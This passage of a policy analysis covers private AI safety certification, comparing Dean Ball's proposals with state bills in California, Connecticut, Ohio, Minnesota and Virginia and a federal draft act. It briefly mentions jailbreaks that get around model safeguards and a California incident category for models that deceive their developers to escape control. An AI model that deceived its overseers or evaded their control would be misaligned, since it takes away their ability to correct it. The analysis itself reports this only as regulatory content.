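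So far, the clearest interference with the federal center has come from the White House rather than from threatened professions. The center stopped publishing its evaluations. In a June letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked two White House officials, including Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, about reports that the center had been ordered to stop. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to the same two men. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press they feared the government might alter or mute the center's findings, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and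 money.

This is good evidence for Ball's general worry about political interference, but his remedy only partly addresses it. The officials with fixed seats on his federal commission would include the director of NIST, who is now the center's acting director, and the head of the White House science office, one of the two men the center's senior staff would report to. A private certifier would have the advantage of being able to keep publishing when the White House preferred silence, but the commission could revoke its license.

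### Developers share secrets more readily with a private body

Frontier developers could make their models safer by telling each other about attacks and defenses, but competitors who share information directly risk an antitrust investigation, so they need an intermediary. Ball thinks they would hesitate to use a regulator, which might use the information against them or pass it to another agency that would. He points to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

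The Forum is an odd model for a certifier, however, because it has no power to punish the companies that confide in it. A licensed certifier could take away a developer's legal protection, so a company that found a serious flaw in its own model would have reason to hide it from anyone with that power, public or private. Some public bodies also earn the kind of trust the Forum relies on. American pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before the aviation regulator sees the reports. Willingness to share such information seems to depend mostly on whether the recipient can use it against the person who gives it.

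The premise may even be backward for national security secrets. Leicht expects governments to increasingly treat the most capable models as strategic assets. Officials might then exempt these models from private oversight because they don't trust private certifiers to keep such information safe. Developers would have an incentive to ask for the exemption, because it is much easier to argue that a private inspector is a security risk than that the government is one. The likely result is that either the government would oversee most of the models that matter, or a few favored developers would escape the standards that everyone else had to meet.

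The government could instead require certifiers to meet a strict security standard. Leicht prefers this, but notes that new certifiers would find it much harder to enter the market, and that officials would in practice decide which ones could exist. Private firms such as defense contractors can do classified work, but only with the government's permission. Some of the tests would also depend on the government. IFP expects tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to come partly from other federal departments, and wants the federal center to use classified intelligence on foreign AI.

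### Competing bodies discover better methods

If several certifiers test models in different ways, one may find a better method that the others can copy. Mueller and Yoo make a similar case for letting several voluntary standards compete. Competition rewards what the buyer can observe, though. A developer will notice at once if a certifier is cheap or quick, but it may never learn whether the certifier's methods prevented a catastrophe, since catastrophes are rare. Competition could therefore lower standards as easily as raise them.

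Competition in *testing* has a clearer benefit. Models can do well on a familiar test because they have in effect seen the questions before, so it helps if several organizations write new questions and keep them private. DualChem shows that an agency can arrange this too. The agency could commission rival tests from several companies and compare the results, without letting each company decide who deserves protection from lawsuits.

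Mueller and Yoo, both at the University of Pennsylvania's law school, favor *voluntary consensus standards*, an approach quite different from Ball's certifiers. Companies, academics, engineers and civil society groups negotiate these standards in open organizations such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has long set many of the internet's basic protocols. The task force has no formal membership, and anyone can join the discussion on its mailing lists. Standards can also apply to management. The international standard for information security, for example, covers how companies organize the protection of their data.

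They call open standards a "second-best" solution. The ideal system would be expert, quick, cheap to enforce and democratically accountable, but these qualities conflict, and no real institution has them all. They cite the economist Harold Demsetz's warning against the "nirvana" fallacy of rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They argue that open standards draw on more expertise, adapt sooner and apply across borders more easily than traditional regulation does in practice. They concede that the standards are voluntary, that industry may capture the process and that it may lack democratic legitimacy.

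Ball's licensed certifiers both write a standard and inspect developers against it, whereas an open standards body only writes a document that anyone may use. The body needs no license, and adopting its standard doesn't in itself protect a company from lawsuits. Its open process gives outsiders a say in the text, which Ball's scheme doesn't guarantee, but someone else must decide who inspects the developers.

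The record of internet standards may also be a poor guide to safety standards. A web browser that ignored the common protocols couldn't load most pages, so its maker has a strong reason to follow them. A model that ignored a standard on biological weapons would work just as well for nearly all its customers, so its developer would face much less market pressure to comply. One could combine the two approaches by having licensed certifiers check developers against a single open standard. That would improve public participation but give up the competition between standards that Ball wants.

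### What the government would still need to know

Leicht's other objection is that the government must be able to stop a dangerous model before its release. The certifiers in Ball's scheme can withdraw a developer's legal protection, but they can't block a release. Officials would have to study today's ordinary commercial models to recognize a dangerous one, and the certifiers would be doing much the same work. The country would have to pay for two sets of experts. Leicht finds that waste tolerable, but he worries more that politicians would lose interest in the public experts once private ones were handling the everyday problems, and that the government's competence would decline just when it was most needed.

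IFP thinks the government was largely unprepared for new models in spring 2026, despite more than a year of warnings. By its account, the White House hastily set up a task force after the release of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting about the cyberattacks such models might make possible.

Despite these concerns, Leicht accepts private governance in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, but only alongside "serious maintenance and expansion of relevant state capacity". His prediction of decay is plausible, but the federal center became weak without any national certification scheme, so rejecting private certifiers would not by itself make it stronger.

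Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. In December 2026, they argued that the United States has built up a "regulatory debt" by governing new technology with laws meant for other industries. The term adapts "technical debt", which programmers use for the growing extra work caused by building on hasty code. In their view, rules for a few frontier developers would leave most of the problem unsolved. AI companies depend on cloud services, search engines, app stores and personal data, all of which Congress has left largely unregulated. The new agency would therefore enforce rules on competition and data protection as well as on safety testing and transparency.

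They also question FINRA, the brokerage regulator that supporters of private oversight cite as a precedent. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of FINRA, and the heads of OpenAI and Microsoft praised the idea. But FINRA enforces securities laws that Congress passed, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees its work. Even so, the advocacy group Better Markets sees little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately. A commission would also oversee Ball's certifiers, but they would have no comparable body of AI safety law to enforce.

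The agency that Ramzanali and Lenhart describe would have such broad powers that nearly every industry would have a reason to lobby it, as Ball predicts. Their account of decades of congressional neglect also makes it hard to believe that Congress will soon create such an agency and fund it properly.

### A poor agency and a well-funded one

The private side has a better case than the federal center as it stands in December 2026. Most of its advantage would disappear against an agency with the British institute's budget and staff, a mandate limited to catastrophic risk, and private testers under contract. The arguments about hiring and funding would no longer favor the private body, and the argument about lobbying would be much weaker. The private body could still revise a standard without formal rulemaking and publish findings that a president disliked. The agency would have better access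 to classified information, and Congress could give it the power to stop a release.

The premises therefore mostly favor private bodies over a poor agency. Supporters can fairly reply that Congress tends to create poor agencies. But Ball's scheme also depends on a public commission that can tell careful certifiers from negligent ones, and Congress would have to fund that commission.

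## Whether certification prevents conflicting state rules

Supporters of certification argue that it could spare developers from conflicting state rules without action by Congress. One state would license certifiers, and other states would copy its statute and license the same ones. A developer that satisfied its certifier would then be protected in every participating state. Andrew Freedman, co-founder and chief executive of Fathom, argued in Axios' *Bill spotlight* that the approach was "not going to be a patchwork solution" and could become national without a federal law. California's SB 813 had just stalled for the year, and Freedman expected similar bills in two other states soon.

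States have adopted nearly uniform laws before without Congress requiring it. Every state has enacted some form of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales and other business dealings.

In Ball's scheme, a developer picks one certifier and follows only that certifier's standard, just as a company that hires one accounting firm doesn't have to satisfy the others. Competing certifiers could therefore publish different standards without subjecting a developer to conflicting rules within a state. A developer operating in several states would avoid conflicts only if each state licensed its chosen certifier for the same risks and with the same standard. A federal commission, which Ball would prefer, would avoid that problem.

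"Escaping the patchwork" can also mean having one *technical standard*, so that a developer can test a model once and sell it everywhere. It can mean having the same *legal protection* in each state, so that the developer can predict the legal consequences of an accident. Or it can mean *relief from other state laws*, such as requirements to file separate incident reports in California and New York.

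A certifier can provide a common technical standard without any statute by running the same tests wherever the developer sells the model. Only a legislature can grant legal protection or relief from other laws. Ball's safe harbor, for example, would protect a developer from some tort claims but wouldn't excuse it from a state's reporting deadline. By December 2026, three states had passed laws on independent verification, and none offered relief from other laws.

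### How California's legal reward shrank

SB 813 began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. In March 2025 its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the contents with a certification scheme. The reward for developers shrank with almost every major rewrite, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. If a certified AI model injured someone or damaged property, its developer could use the certificate as an *affirmative defense*, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. A hospital that sued over a cyberattack would lose if the developer proved the model was certified at the time, even if the developer had been careless. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis,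 *SB 813* (2025), called this "civil immunity".

The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyzed the May 1 version of the bill, which replaced the defense with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had used reasonable care. The bill did not advance any further that year.

When SB 813 came back in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. The new version created a state commission to designate IVOs. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) named Fathom as the bill's source. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7. By summer, the bill also required the commission to write "minimum compliance" standards, for meeting existing state law, and "advanced safety" standards, for systems that did substantially better. In July, an Assembly committee added a modest substitute for the presumption. If someone sues over harm from an AI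 system, an audit done under one of the standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

Amendments on August 24 removed the commission and both kinds of standard. The legislature passed the amended bill on August 30, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9.

Under the final law, the Government Operations Agency designates certifiers and has until January 1, 2028, to publish its requirements. Developers don't have to hire a certifier or undergo an audit. A developer that does gets no safe harbor, no legal presumption in its favor and no exemption from any other California law. Its lawyers can tell a jury about the audit, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

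Even this may add little, because American courts generally let companies show that they followed industry standards. The sentence about evidence also requires only that someone performed an audit, not that the company passed it. If the auditor had warned about the weakness that an attacker later used, the hospital would want the jury to see the audit too. The sentence also doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, so a developer could perhaps get the same benefit from an auditor the state had never designated.

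The law also leaves unclear which audits qualify. An audit must follow a standard "identified" under the law, but the law doesn't specify who identifies standards or how. The Business Software Alliance's *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent the day after the August amendments, raised this problem. The final text has the agency convene working groups to gather opinions on which standards to identify, but doesn't resolve the problem.

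Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It sets up a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Until the August amendments, SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 passed. Newsom used the signing to ask the federal government for "robust, national regulations", which suggests that he doesn't expect the California scheme to become the national standard on its own.

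### What other states have done

Virginia acted before California but only commissioned a study. Its legislature passed the measure by votes of 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, according to Fathom (2026), which presented Virginia as the first state to advance the IVO model. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directed the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study whether a certification framework was feasible and to report by November 1, 2026. The commission had to consider whether the relevant risks are measurable, what standards already exist, what other states do and what a framework would cost. If it favored a framework, it also had to assess licensing and decide whether the state's information technology agency could run the scheme. Another Virginia bill from the same year would have given that agency the licensing job without a study (Virginia General Assembly, 2026).

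Connecticut has gone furthest toward running a certification scheme. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires the Department of Consumer Protection to run a pilot program with up to five certifiers. The section takes effect on October 1, 2027, according to an official analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), and the pilot ends on March 31, 2031. The department must run it "within available appropriations", so the act doesn't guarantee new money.

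A verified developer in Connecticut can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over injury or property damage, but only if the suit concerns a risk that the state approved the certifier to check. The developer can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the certifier or failed to make a correction the certifier required.

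Bills in Ohio and Minnesota offer much more. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have the attorney general license certifiers, and the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) would give that power to the commissioner of commerce. Both would create a rebuttable presumption against liability when a verified model causes injury or damage. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists three House committee hearings on the Ohio bill in March 2026 and had not listed a fourth by September 1. Minnesota's bill also dates from March 2026.

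| Measure | Voluntary for developers? | Licensing authority | Who sets the standard | Legal reward | Other states' certificates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 813 (law, September 2026) | Yes | Government Operations Agency | Certifiers propose their methods; the agency sets criteria for certifiers and consults on standards | An audit counts as relevant evidence | No recognition |
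| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 (law, study only) | No scheme yet | None yet | Nobody yet | None | The study covers other states' practices |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (law, pilot from October 2027) | Yes | Department of Consumer Protection | Certifiers propose it; the department approves | Verification counts as evidence in private injury and damage suits | No recognition; the state must recommend reciprocity legislation by the end of 2028, where it would help |
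| Ohio HB 628 (bill, heard in committee) | Yes | Attorney general | Certifiers propose it; the attorney general approves | A strong rebuttable presumption against liability | No recognition |
| Minnesota SF 4636 (bill, introduced March 2026) | Yes | Commissioner of commerce | Certifiers propose it; the commissioner approves | A rebuttable presumption against liability | No recognition |

The last column shows the biggest problem for the claim that a national standard will emerge. A certifier licensed in Ohio would have to apply again in Minnesota, Connecticut and California, and each state could turn it down. Connecticut is the only one of the five with a plan to address this, and the plan is slow. The state will finish its evaluation at the end of 2028, and a university institute will report to the legislature by January 31, 2029. The legislature would then have to pass another law, and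 the other states would have to agree.

California's law requires the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing auditing standards and to let certifiers reuse audits and reports they prepared for substantially similar requirements. This could reduce certifiers' paperwork somewhat, but it doesn't make another state's license valid in California.

### Similar bills, different rules

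The states are clearly copying from each other, or from a common draft. Ohio's bill, Minnesota's bill and Virginia's study law all describe a certifier as a body that checks AI against "standards reflecting best practices for the prevention of personal injury and property damage". Connecticut uses nearly the same words and adds data privacy and other harms. Minnesota's list of what a certifier's application must include follows Ohio's almost item by item. Fathom is the most likely common source, since it sponsored the California bill, testified for the Ohio one and publicly celebrated the laws in Virginia and Connecticut.

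This is evidence for Freedman's prediction, but small differences between the bills would matter a lot in practice, as a comparison of the Ohio and Minnesota bills shows.

The Ohio and Minnesota bills both give certified developers a "rebuttable presumption against liability", but only Ohio's explains how to rebut it. A plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher bar than the usual one in civil cases, that the developer did something on a specific list. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the certifier, hiding a newly discovered risk from it and ignoring a correction it ordered. The plaintiff would also have to show that this conduct caused the harm. A developer that was merely careless but told its certifier everything and followed its orders would probably win. Ohio's presumption would therefore work much like Ball's safe harbor, though it is broader in that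 it isn't limited to harm from misuse. Minnesota's bill has no such list, so its courts would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a plaintiff might well win by proving ordinary negligence.

The bills also differ on who could become a certifier. Ohio's would require independence from the AI "industry", while Minnesota's would require independence from the AI "community", although it uses "industry" in its rule on revoking licenses. Minnesota's wording may just be loose drafting, but read literally, it could exclude a nonprofit staffed by academic AI researchers that Ohio would accept.

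Even a certifier with licenses in both states could end up with two standards. Under both bills, it could change its methods as soon as it notified the state, and officials would have six months to reject the change. Suppose the certifier adopts a new test for hacking ability, and Minnesota accepts it but Ohio doesn't. The certifier would have 30 days to revise its Ohio plan and consider whether it must reassess models it verified under the previous version. It could drop the new test everywhere to keep a single standard, but then the most cautious state would hold back improvements in all the others.

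After the same serious incident, a certifier could also lose its license in one state and keep it in another. Ohio and Minnesota would both require officials to revoke a certifier's license if a model it had verified caused the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent, though officials could first give the certifier a chance to fix the problem. Connecticut's commissioner may choose to suspend or revoke approval, but only if the harm reflects a material flaw in the certifier's methods or procedures.

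California's law differs more fundamentally. It defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, whereas an Ohio certifier would check whether a model's risks were acceptably low. California's law also requires certifiers to have expertise in assessing risk, so one organization could do both checks, but passing one wouldn't necessarily mean passing the other.

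A common *technical* standard still looks achievable. Connecticut asks applicants to explain how their methods fit with guidance from NIST and international standards bodies, and California's agency has to consider similar material. If most certifiers use the same few documents, a developer could meet several states' expectations with one set of tests. That would happen because the underlying standards were already national or international, and would depend little on states licensing certifiers.

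Every state that has passed a law has ended up offering certified developers less than a presumption. Virginia offers nothing yet, and California and Connecticut offer a rule about evidence. The stronger protection exists only in bills that haven't passed. Legislators may want to see certifiers at work before giving up other people's legal claims, and Connecticut's pilot could persuade them. For now, a developer that joined to get predictable treatment in court would not get it.

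States also copy each other's mandates. The RAISE Act largely follows SB 53, as does an Illinois law that adds compulsory audits. If states can build a national standard by copying each other, they can do it with mandates as well as certification, and so far the mandates for frontier developers are more alike than the certification schemes.

### Relief from other state laws

A legislature could let a certificate replace some of its requirements. California's SB 53 already allows the state to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of its own. A similar clause could treat a developer with a valid certificate as having met, for example, the duty to publish a risk assessment for each new model. If California and New York both adopted the clause, one certificate would replace two sets of reports.

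None of the five measures contains one. An earlier version of Connecticut's bill came closest. According to an analysis in the files of the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), it would have created a "safe harbor program" that gave AI users some protection from the state's data privacy and unfair trade practices laws if they followed approved guidelines. Under the pilot that Connecticut enacted instead, a company can't mention its verification when the state takes enforcement action against it.

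Legislators would have clear reasons to resist certification. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give the public and state officials information they can read for themselves. A certificate would replace much of that information with a private body's judgment, and a state that accepted certificates from elsewhere would be relying on a private body that another state had chosen.

### The arguments over the bills

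The politicians who sponsored these measures mostly argued that the measures would keep up with technology, and said less about uniform rules. In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), McNerney said independent experts could "nimbly adapt to evolving technology". James Maroney, the senator who led Connecticut's effort, made much the same argument in a statement that Fathom published. David Rutigliano, a senior Republican on the House committee that handled the bill, called it "a light regulatory touch" that would give businesses a predictable framework. Freedman called the pilot a "proof of concept" that the country had been waiting for.

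After Newsom signed SB 813, Sen. Jerry McNerney emphasized California's leadership rather than any national standard. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the senator's office, quotes him as saying that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so". Supporters of preemption object to this kind of state leadership.

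Under Connecticut's act, each certifier in the pilot proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own targets, and the department decides whether to approve them. Five certifiers could therefore bring five different safety goals into one state. Fathom has publicly described the pilot differently, writing that the state sets the safety goals and certifiers work out how to meet them. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Regulatory Markets*, gave the same description in Fathom's statement.

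The registered supporters of SB 813 in July were mostly advocacy groups and foundations, including the Alliance for Secure AI, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Omidyar Network. The Alliance liked that the bill would keep technical requirements out of the statute, where they might be obsolete before they took effect. The supporters also included Eticas, which audits algorithms, but no frontier developer.

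Several opponents argued that certification would worsen the patchwork of state rules. TechNet, a technology trade association, told the committee that California's definition of an advanced standard would add to "a growing patchwork rather than reducing it". It cited Ohio's bill and Connecticut's pilot, and warned that developers could face technically incompatible sets of best practices.

This objection is only partly convincing. A developer can ignore a voluntary scheme, so two such schemes don't conflict the way two mandates can. The August amendments also removed the definition that TechNet disliked. But a developer that wants the reward in every state might still have to satisfy a different standard in each one.

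The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, where Ball now works, continued to oppose the bill after the amendments. It feared that California would diverge from international standards. It also argued that a voluntary audit might not stay voluntary. If the law makes an audit relevant in court, a company without one may worry about how that will look to a jury, and may buy one as insurance. The association asked for a clause that would stop claimants from using the lack of an audit to prove negligence. The final law provides only that failing to meet a standard doesn't by itself create liability, so companies might still feel they need an audit in California, even though the law gives them little in return.

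The California Chamber of Commerce objected for a different reason, arguing that seven commissioners couldn't possibly understand AI in every field, including medicine, finance and transportation. The legislature addressed this by dropping the commission. The Chamber and TechNet had earlier joined other trade groups in a letter about AB 1405 that called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and asked for professional standards, independence rules and consequences for bad auditors. SB 813 and AB 1405 partly provide these, but the opponents wanted them to come from established national or international bodies.

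The Ohio Chamber of Commerce, unlike California's, testified in favor of its state's bill, HB 628, as did Fathom, Hadfield and the Alliance for Secure AI. One plausible reason is that Ohio's bill would protect companies in court and California's no longer did. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the bills differed in other ways too, and the version California's Chamber opposed would have created a new state commission. In Connecticut, CBIA's *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* listed the pilot among the business association's concerns, under the heading of uncertainty for developers.

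Ohio's protection may not be worth much yet. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which estimates the cost of bills, expected the presumption to affect very few court cases in the near term because the technology is so new.

### One developer in California, New York and Ohio

Suppose that Ohio passes HB 628 as written. A large frontier developer sells its model in California, New York and Ohio, and hires a certifier that has both an Ohio license and a California designation. The model passes. The developer would still have the following duties:

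- **California:** It must meet every requirement of SB 53, from publishing a safety framework to reporting incidents. Under other state laws, it must put hidden labels in the images, video and audio that its systems generate. If it runs a companion chatbot, it must tell users who might be fooled that the chatbot is artificial, and must have a plan for users who express suicidal thoughts.
- **New York:** From January 2027 it must also comply with the RAISE Act, including its separate disclosure statement, its fees and any further reporting rules that the state's AI office writes.
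- **Ohio:** It has new duties to its certifier. It must cooperate with continuous monitoring, disclose new risks and make any corrections that the certifier orders, or it will lose its verification.

The certificate doesn't remove any of the developer's obligations in California or New York, and it creates the ones in Ohio. It might make some of the compliance work cheaper, because the developer could use the certifier's test results in the model reports that California and New York require. But results from any competent outside evaluator would work too, whether or not a state had licensed the evaluator.

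If criminals use the model to shut down hospitals in all three states, the developer must report the attack separately to New York and California, by each state's deadline, and tell its certifier about any new risk the attack reveals.

The hospitals then sue, each in its own state under that state's law. The New York hospital brings an ordinary negligence claim, and no New York statute gives the certificate special weight. The California hospital brings much the same claim, and the jury hears about the audit if the audit followed one of the standards the state has identified. The Ohio hospital has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, something like a decision to hide a known weakness from the certifier, and has to show that this caused the shutdown. If all three proved that the developer had been careless but honest, the New York and California hospitals could win, and the Ohio hospital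 would probably lose.

Ohio's attorney general would also have to revoke the certifier's license, unless the public interest justified giving the certifier time to fix its methods. After a revocation, the developer would probably have no presumption against later claims in Ohio until another licensed certifier verified the model. California's agency could let the original certifier continue certifying.

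## Alternative to federal preemption, or part of it

No state can excuse a developer from another state's laws, but Congress can. Ball already preferred a federal version of private certification in April 2025. A federal certification law could leave state laws in place or override them. If it overrides them, Congress is offering certification in return for preemption rather than as an alternative to it.

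The most detailed federal draft of 2026 makes private certification part of federal preemption. It requires developers to undergo inspection and takes away much of states' power to regulate how companies develop AI, but injured people can still sue. In Ball's original scheme, inspection is voluntary, and people injured through misuse of an inspected developer's models lose some of their claims.

### Ball's draft preemption law

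In autumn 2025, after leaving the White House and soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Ball published a federal bill of his own. He introduced it in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* as a modest step for a country that doesn't yet agree on what AI is. The text, Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, would require two kinds of disclosure:

- A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years would publish a safety framework. It would explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities and when it would stop training or deploying a model.
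- A developer whose language models had at least 25 million monthly users in the United States, or were made mainly for children, would publish a "model specification". This describes how the company wants its model to behave, what limits it has imposed and how it protects minors.

Ball set separate thresholds for safety frameworks and model specifications because the two documents suit different companies. Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily but plans no product until it has built superintelligence, would have to publish a safety framework but not a model specification. Character.AI, which makes popular companion chatbots, would probably have to publish only a model specification. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce both requirements.

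In return, for three years no state could adopt or enforce new obligations on developers concerning algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health, to the extent that these governed how a company develops, trains, evaluates or releases a model. States could still regulate the people who use AI, for instance by restricting what a therapist may do with a chatbot. The federal disclosure duties would continue after the three years ended.

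Read literally, the draft's list would block state disclosure laws for frontier models but permit stricter ones. SB 53 is largely a disclosure law, so it might be preempted, though the word "new" leaves some doubt about existing laws. The list doesn't include a state law requiring every frontier model to pass a security test before release. Ball probably didn't intend this gap, since his post explains that states could not make developers change their systems just to serve local customers.

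The draft mentions certifiers only once and does not create any. It requires a developer's safety framework to explain when the developer will use independent third parties, including verification organizations that state or federal law recognizes. A state could probably still have passed Ball's own certification scheme during the three years, because a voluntary scheme imposes no obligation.

The draft differs most from the April paper in its treatment of lawsuits. Congress would declare tort law better suited than "static regulations or licensure" to governing a technology that changes so fast. Courts hearing common-law claims would consider how the developer had distributed the model and who had "material control" of the system when the harm occurred. For example, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a criminal's access, but it can't do so once the criminal has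 downloaded the model. Neither the distribution method nor control would create a presumption for or against liability, and a careless developer would get no safe harbor, regardless of who had inspected it.

### Ball's change of mind about the courts

Ball traces much of this change to a lawsuit. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son and helped him plan his death. In Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable*, Ball called the complaint well reasoned, but noted that OpenAI had not yet answered it and that it was written to persuade. He added that it was not the kind of case he had in mind when he criticized tort law.

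The lawsuit impressed Ball because it raised a problem that regulators had missed. Much of the complaint concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to Ball, the word does not appear in the European Union's AI Act, Colorado's AI law, SB 1047 or SB 53, which was still pending. Legislators had meanwhile passed many laws against AI manipulation of elections, though he saw few examples of it. He concluded that society would have to discover a system of AI governance, partly by settling disputes over actual injuries, and that nobody would succeed in designing one from the top down.

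Ball still feared that unchecked lawsuits could crush the American AI industry. Earlier that year, Hyperdimensional had described how software companies disclaim liability in contracts that customers can't negotiate, a practice that courts ended long ago for physical products. Ball thought the Raine case might end it for AI too. In August he proposed a statute to guide judges in applying tort law to AI, and he specified that it would not be a liability shield.

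The Raine case is consistent with the April proposal, whose safe harbor covered only misuse and would probably have let the parents sue. Ball's reasoning about the case is harder to reconcile with the proposal. In April he objected that judges and juries would write the first safety standards in whatever order the lawsuits arrived. By August he saw a virtue in that process, because it ties the law to real harm. But lawsuits over misuse would also do that. A hospital that loses its computers to a criminal using an AI model has suffered a real injury, and a court could learn as much from its case as from the Raines'.

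In a later essay for Big Think, Ball praises the common law's ability to adapt but also describes its weaknesses. His example of adaptation is the 19th-century railroads. Under older rules, a railroad would have had to fence its tracks to keep out livestock, but courts in Northern states put that burden on neighboring farmers so that the railroads could grow. However, he says that cases take years and that doctrine differs between states, which creates its own patchwork. He also considers the common law weak against catastrophes such as pandemics, because damages larger than a company's worth add little deterrence. If a company is worth $50 billion, a possible judgment of $500 billion deters it little more than one of $50 billion.

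These concessions narrow the case for certification. A safe harbor removes useful protection where lawsuits work. Outside inspection could add protection where they don't, but a safe harbor is then a poor way to attract developers, since a company that thinks a catastrophe very unlikely won't do much to avoid being sued over one. If inspection matters most for catastrophic risks, it makes more sense to require it than to reward developers for accepting it.

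Ball still supported certifiers, though. Big Think's *Dean Ball*, an author profile from after he left government, still lists him as a policy fellow at Fathom. Within a year he was again arguing for outside inspection, but for a different reason.

### Ball's case for auditors in June 2026

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that invited frontier developers to submit models for government testing 30 days before release. The intelligence agencies would run the program, and most of its details would be secret. Ball argued at the time that the voluntary program would work as a license in practice.

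On June 12, the government imposed export controls that made Anthropic withdraw its new model, Fable 5, though they formally covered only access by foreign nationals. Soon after, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic in a June 30 letter, according to CSIS's *Illinois Mandates Third-Party Audits of Frontier Labs*. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) welcomed the model's return but called American AI policy "still a mess".

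Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, responded in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a list of 35 thoughts that he labeled as his own and not the company's. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he explains that delays are costly because a developer earns back a large share of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up. He adds that companies planned their enormous data centers assuming they could sell worldwide, and that sales to a hundred approved American companies would not pay for them.

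In an interview that month on The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball described how independent verification could have helped. The government was worried about a possible *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. All models have some jailbreaks, so the useful question is how much damage a particular one would allow. Ball wanted expert bodies to investigate and, if the danger was small enough, certify that Anthropic was following good safety practice. He thought this would be better than a few busy officials improvising in private, because outside experts and the public could contribute what they knew.

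The certificate protected a developer from lawsuits in the April paper, but its new purpose in June would be to help protect one from a sudden government order. A private certificate doesn't bind the government, however. Officials who distrusted Anthropic's assurances could also distrust its certifier, unless Congress told them how much weight to give a certificate, which states can't do for the federal government.

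Ball supported a federal law but thought advocates of preemption were mostly attacking the wrong state laws. In the interview, he called the transparency rules of California, New York and Illinois "remarkably similar" and denied that they formed a patchwork. He saw worse problems in state laws on algorithmic pricing and consumer protection, in the hundreds of laws on deepfakes, and in an Illinois law that allows only humans to provide mental health services.

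### The Great American AI Act

The Great American AI Act would bar some state AI laws for three years. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in June 2026 as a discussion draft to get comments before introducing a bill. Obernolte had long supported preemption, and Trahan stricter oversight. The draft's 45 sections also deal with schools, research and layoffs.

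Many of the draft's frontier safety rules, including the deadlines for reporting incidents, come almost word for word from SB 53, but the reports would go to the federal testing center. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws and finds some differences. For example, the draft would count a serious incident even if it harmed nobody, but it omits California's category for models that deceive their developers to escape control.

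Each large frontier developer would have to hire a licensed IVO within a year of the act's passage and every six months after that. The IVO would check whether the developer had obeyed the act and judge whether its safeguards against catastrophic risk were adequate. It could demand unredacted documents. The federal center could order further audits after an incident or a major change to a model, and an IVO might have to file a new report if a model showed unexpected abilities that undermined an earlier favorable finding.

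The center would leave NIST and become a regulator with $100 million a year, ten times its current allocation. It would license IVOs, revoke licenses, and write rules on conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an audit. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a LawAI commentary, Bullock (2026) considers these powers a major advance on state law. Illinois already requires audits, but its law gives no agency explicit power to define a good one, and developers pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors there to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

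Similarly, he argues that in California, Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only in general terms, and that the state cannot realistically demand more. Under the federal draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these documents.

The draft is weaker on what happens after a developer fails an audit. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, and federal and state attorneys general could also ask a court for an injunction. But a developer violates the act by failing to hire an IVO or by withholding records from it. Bullock finds it unclear whether the developer would have to do anything if the IVO reported that its safeguards were inadequate. Nothing in the act clearly allows anyone to stop the release of a model that failed its audit.

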